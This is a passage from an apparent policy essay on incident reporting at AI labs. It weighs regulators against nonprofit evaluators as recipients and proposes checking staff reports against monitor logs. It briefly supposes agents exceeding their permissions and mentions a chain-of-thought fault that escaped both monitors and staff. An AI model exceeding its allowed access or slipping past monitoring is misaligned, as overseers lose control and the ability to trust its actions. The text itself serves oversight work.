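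A regulator would be a poor recipient of near-miss reports because the lab could fear enforcement. Wei and Heim add that regulators may avoid asking for reports that would make the regulators themselves look bad. Nonprofit evaluators are a more realistic choice for now. Redwood Research and METR have investigated model behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic plans to have METR review Anthropic's own incidents. These evaluators have technical expertise and no power to punish, but they see only what a lab agrees to show them.

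A lab that wanted to start now should have the company office receive reports, give safety staff first say in urgent repairs, and send summaries without names to the other frontier labs. An outside body whose records are legally protected would also help, mainly for engineers whose own company has failed to respond.

### Checking reports against the logs

A lab could measure its reporting channel better than most hospitals can, because software records much of what agents do. Suppose its monitors find 60 cases in a year in which an agent exceeded its permissions, and staff had reported 12 of them. The reporting rate is 20%, and a rise to 40% the next year would be evidence that protection was working. The company office should make the comparison itself and, as with an amnesty, publish only totals.

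The measure would still miss faults that escape both monitors and staff, as the chain-of-thought error did across several models.
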